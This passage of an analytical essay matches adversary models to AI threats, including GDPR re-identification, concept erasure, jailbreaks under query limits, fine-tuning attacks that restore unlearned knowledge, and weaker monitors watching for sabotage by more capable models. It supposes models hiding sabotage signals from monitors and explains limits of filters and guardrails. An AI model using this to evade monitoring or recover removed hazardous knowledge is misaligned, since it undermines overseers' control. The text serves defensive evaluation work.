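Regulators could avoid forecasting such prices by assuming an intruder with unlimited money, time and outside information, but nearly all detailed data about human behaviour would then be personal, because someone who already had everyone's messages, bank records and location history could identify people in almost any such dataset. An organisation would therefore gain little legally from removing names or publishing less detail. Critics think regulators have already gone too far in this direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that they have interpreted the GDPR into a "law of everything".

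This is a good argument for limiting the adversary, which Recital 26 already does. It does not justify still assuming that the adversary is a person with a search engine once agents are cheap and widely available. The Bureau's attack on the 2010 census tables used standard optimisation software, which an ordinary organisation could also obtain.

The holder-by-holder approach partly addresses the critics' complaint, because it relieves recipients of GDPR duties if they lack the means to identify anyone. It works best for data such as a table of test results labelled with random codes, where the list of codes may be the only practical way to find a name. It helps less with detailed free text, because almost any company can afford a language model. If agents keep getting cheaper, a realistic intruder may eventually be able to identify people in most collections of personal writing. The GDPR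 would then cover those collections even under a test that does not assume an unlimited adversary.

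## Which adversary fits which AI threat

European law sets a standard for how hard someone might try to identify a person, but developers who make other removal claims about AI systems have to choose the adversary themselves. The table lists a suitable class of adversary for each of five threats. The last column gives the weakest guarantee that would be enough against each threat.

| Adversary | Access | Compute | Prior knowledge | Time horizon | Weakest guarantee that suffices |
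|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network's own later layers | The edited representation and anything that bypasses the edit | One pass through the remaining layers | What those layers learned in training | Until the next training run | Decisions stay the same when the attribute changes |
| A user with only query access | Prompts and outputs | Large, but with limited queries | Public documents and known attacks | As long as the service runs | A low total chance of success within the query limit, retested as attacks improve |
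| Someone who downloads and retrains the weights | The whole model | A training budget | Text on the subject and the removal method | Unlimited | Restoring the knowledge costs more than the adversary can spend, or at least as much as getting it elsewhere |
| A monitor less capable than the model it reads | The model's text and actions | Less than the model's | Examples of misbehaviour | Until the action takes effect | The monitor catches a stated share of named behaviours at a stated false alarm rate |
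| Someone who attacks an archive years later | A fixed copy | Whatever exists by then | Everything published by then | Until the secret loses its value | Protection that lasts that long |

### A network's own later layers

If a developer erases gender at one layer of a hiring model so that it won't affect the decision, the adversary is the rest of the network. Linear probes at the edited layer are too small a class of adversary to show that the erasure achieved this. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that helps to estimate the distances of galaxies. After the model's first block of layers, a linear probe could predict how spread out a galaxy looked with an R² of 0.903, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. LEACE reduced this to 0, but after the attention step of the next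 block the R² was back up to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited network. The edit did make distance harder to read at the end of the network, so the later layers had not fully compensated for it.

Probing every layer would not settle the question either, because a visual cue can become almost unreadable to a linear probe and still affect an image classifier's decision (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). This can happen, for example, when later computation has already absorbed the cue's effect.

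Requiring that no function can read the attribute at any layer is too strict. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that when the attribute and the task are correlated, keeping what the task needs may unavoidably leave the attribute partly predictable. A network can also contain an attribute without relying on it. Fel and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6%. Penalties for letting its output depend on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. Under three of these penalties, the original probe could still read the background almost perfectly. Keeping an attribute readable is useful because a monitor can continue to check for it.

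A developer can test the guarantee in the table by changing only the attribute in otherwise identical inputs and comparing the decisions. This is easy when the attribute is the background of a picture, but harder when it is gender in a CV, where many details may hint at it. The developer also has to repeat the test after further training. When Fel and colleagues penalised a fixed direction, the network moved the background information to another direction.

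### A user with only query access

A fixed list of test prompts represents too small a class of adversaries, because users can see which prompts fail and try others. NIST describes a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt, and concludes that developers must keep monitoring and updating their systems. A success rate per prompt can also mislead. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone limited to 20 has a 2% chance. Such a limit works only if users can't avoid it by opening more accounts.

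A company that hosts a model can filter requests, close accounts and correct a weakness after discovering it, so it doesn't need an edit that survives retraining. Assuming that every user has the weights would waste much of this benefit of hosting. But if someone steals the weights, the company faces the adversary in the next row of the table.

### Someone who downloads and retrains the weights

A developer who tests an open-weight model only with prompts, or with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, will overestimate how well it resists attack. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps and would have cost less than $140 in rented computing. The adversary can also choose when to attack, since nobody can recall downloaded copies of the model.

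An adversary with an unlimited budget is too strong an assumption, because it could train a new model from scratch and would not need the released one. The adversary's budget must therefore be limited, but the developer can also compare the released model with other sources. If the adversary can get the same knowledge more cheaply from another model, restoring it to this one gives little extra help. This comparison is the weaker of the two alternatives in the table. If every developer uses the others' models as an excuse, none has a reason to remove anything. The excuse also fails if the other sources disappear.

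### A monitor less capable than the model

A developer wants a monitor to succeed, so the guarantee here is a minimum success rate instead of a maximum. If a weak monitor finds nothing, the text may still contain signs of sabotage that a better reader would notice. Measuring the steganographic gap can reveal some of these cases, but only if the developer has a suitable trusted reader to compare with the monitor. The opposite mistake is to show in the laboratory that a powerful reader can detect sabotage and then deploy a cheaper one, so developers need to test the monitor they will run.

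Developers usually have good reasons to run a filter weaker than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and that someone would then have to align the filter. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter with substantially less computing power can reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The models in the proof are contrived, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how often filters fail on ordinary models.

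A perfect monitor may be impossible, however much computing power it has. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a monitor that can stop a program before each action. Suppose the rule it enforces is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether a sequence of actions breaks it. A monitor that catches every violation must then also block infinitely many permitted sequences, and one that never blocks a permitted sequence must miss infinitely many violations. The rule "never start a program that will eventually leak data" is undecidable for programs in general. But a monitor can enforce "never start a program that leaks data in its first million steps" by first running each program in isolation for a million steps, provided the test reproduces the conditions the program would meet outside.

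Even when a monitor can check a rule, stricter monitoring produces more false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is sabotage, and the monitor catches 90% of sabotage but wrongly flags 1% of other actions. Among a million actions, it will flag 90 of the 100 cases of sabotage and about 10,000 harmless actions. Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining ten will give the developer many more false alarms to investigate.

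### Someone who attacks an archive years later

If data must stay secret for decades, the assumed adversary should include future computers and algorithms, because some guarantees hold only against today's. Developers can prepare for faster computers by using longer keys, because each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. Better algorithms are harder to plan for. According to Live Science's *AI found a weakness*, an AI model supplied the final piece of an attack on a heavily studied encryption system. A cryptographer interviewed for the article saw no need to change ciphers or keys, and thought it mattered more that AI could examine thousands of algorithms that few experts had had time to study. An archive may therefore be at greater risk if its cipher is obscure than if it is well known.

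Data can be protected against every possible algorithm, but only by adding noise to it or encrypting it with a random key as long as the message. Both are excessive for a password that will change next month, but they may be justified for a patient's genome, which may need to stay private for the lifetimes of the patient and their children.

### Worst-case and realistic adversaries

Supporters of worst-case guarantees emphasise that adversaries choose their methods after the release, when they can study the defence. Swanberg and colleagues note that defining privacy by the worst case lets researchers compare different methods. Older definitions that depended on the dataset have also performed poorly. Nasr and colleagues mention k-anonymity, which treats a record as private if at least k records are similar. Such definitions often fail when records contain many details.

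Supporters of realistic modelling reply that worst-case protection can make data or models much less useful, which tempts developers to keep the formal definition but weaken the guarantee until it offers little protection. Nasr and colleagues describe researchers who trained models with essentially meaningless guarantees, hoping that actual privacy would be much stronger. One group argued that language models with an ε of 100,000 might be safe in practice. Defending against a larger class of adversaries can also fail for technical reasons. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested methods that remove quadratic as well as linear information. All the quadratic methods backfired in some way, whereas LEACE, which removes only linear information, reliably made features harder to learn.

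A worst-case guarantee also says little about particular harms until someone specifies the adversary's goal. The 73% limit for ε = 1, for instance, applies to a choice between two equally likely records. Suppose the real concern is instead that an adversary might extract secrets from 1,000 independent people, each of which it could guess 1% of the time without the release. For δ = 0, the formula of Swanberg and colleagues limits its success rate for each person to

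e / (e − 1 + 1/0.01) = 2.7%

On average, the adversary can recover at most 27 of the 1,000 secrets, compared with 10 by guessing alone. The calculation assumes the adversary has a realistic goal and realistic starting knowledge, but unlimited computing power.

The two positions can be combined in this way because some restrictions on the adversary are safer than others. A developer often knows which harms matter, and better computers don't invalidate an assumption about the adversary's goal. Assumptions about the adversary's compute and outside knowledge are much more likely to fail after release.

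How cautious a developer should be depends mainly on whether it can still respond to attacks after release. A developer that hosts its model can assume a realistic adversary, watch for attacks and change the defence. One that publishes weights or a dataset can't change the defence later, so it should assume the strongest adversary likely to appear while the information still matters. If no available edit holds up against that adversary, the developer has to decide whether the benefits of publishing justify the risk, even if an edit passes tests against weaker adversaries.

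### How quickly attackers are improving

Any realistic model of an adversary needs a forecast of its capabilities, and recent evidence suggests that the forecast should allow for rapid growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. On mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A developer who assumed in early 2025 that models could not automate an attack because it took a skilled person a full day would already need to reconsider.

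The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the available data were not enough to test one possible bias. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, that is about four months of progress, so it matters little to someone who must protect data for ten years.

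METR found less AI progress on tasks that require judgement. Its staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This limitation will slow some adversaries more than others. Someone retraining a model can score it after every attempt, so an AI agent can search for better attacks automatically, but an adversary matching anonymous posts to names often has no easy way to check whether a match is correct.

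In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using such agents had increased since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, at low cost. They exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. It believed good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

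These were break-ins, so they are only indirect evidence about attempts to recover removed information, but they matter to a company that relies on keeping its weights secret. They also suggest which parts of an adversary class are changing fastest. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Defences that depend on an attack being slow or tedious are therefore likely to weaken first.

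### Making "the model no longer knows X" testable

Suppose a developer says that its open-weight model "no longer knows X", where X is a hazardous area of biology. This claim is too vague to refute. It could mean that the model does badly on a test, or that its weights contain nothing useful about X. If someone fine-tunes the model and it then answers questions about X, the developer can reply that the fine-tuning taught it the answers.

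A testable claim that information about X has been removed must specify the adversary, including its access to the weights and its knowledge of the removal method. The adversary's budget should cover both computing and text about X, because either may be the main obstacle. The baseline should be a model that was never exposed to information about X. Building one at full size is expensive, and a pair of smaller models is an imperfect substitute, since the benefit of suppression in *DETER* ranged from 3-fold to 20-fold depending on model size.

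The claim also needs an upper limit on the score, since a never-exposed model may learn X cheaply too. It should have an end date, because people will invent better attacks, and it should state whether the adversary may put text about X in the prompt, since filtered models can use such text. With invented numbers and a four-option test on which guessing scores 25%, the developer could write:

> Before 2029, nobody who has the weights and knows our removal method will be able to use 1,000 hours on an H100 chip and 300 million tokens of text about X to raise this model's score on test T above 40%, or more than two percentage points above the best score anyone could get from a never-exposed model with the same budget. This claim does not cover prompts that contain information about X.
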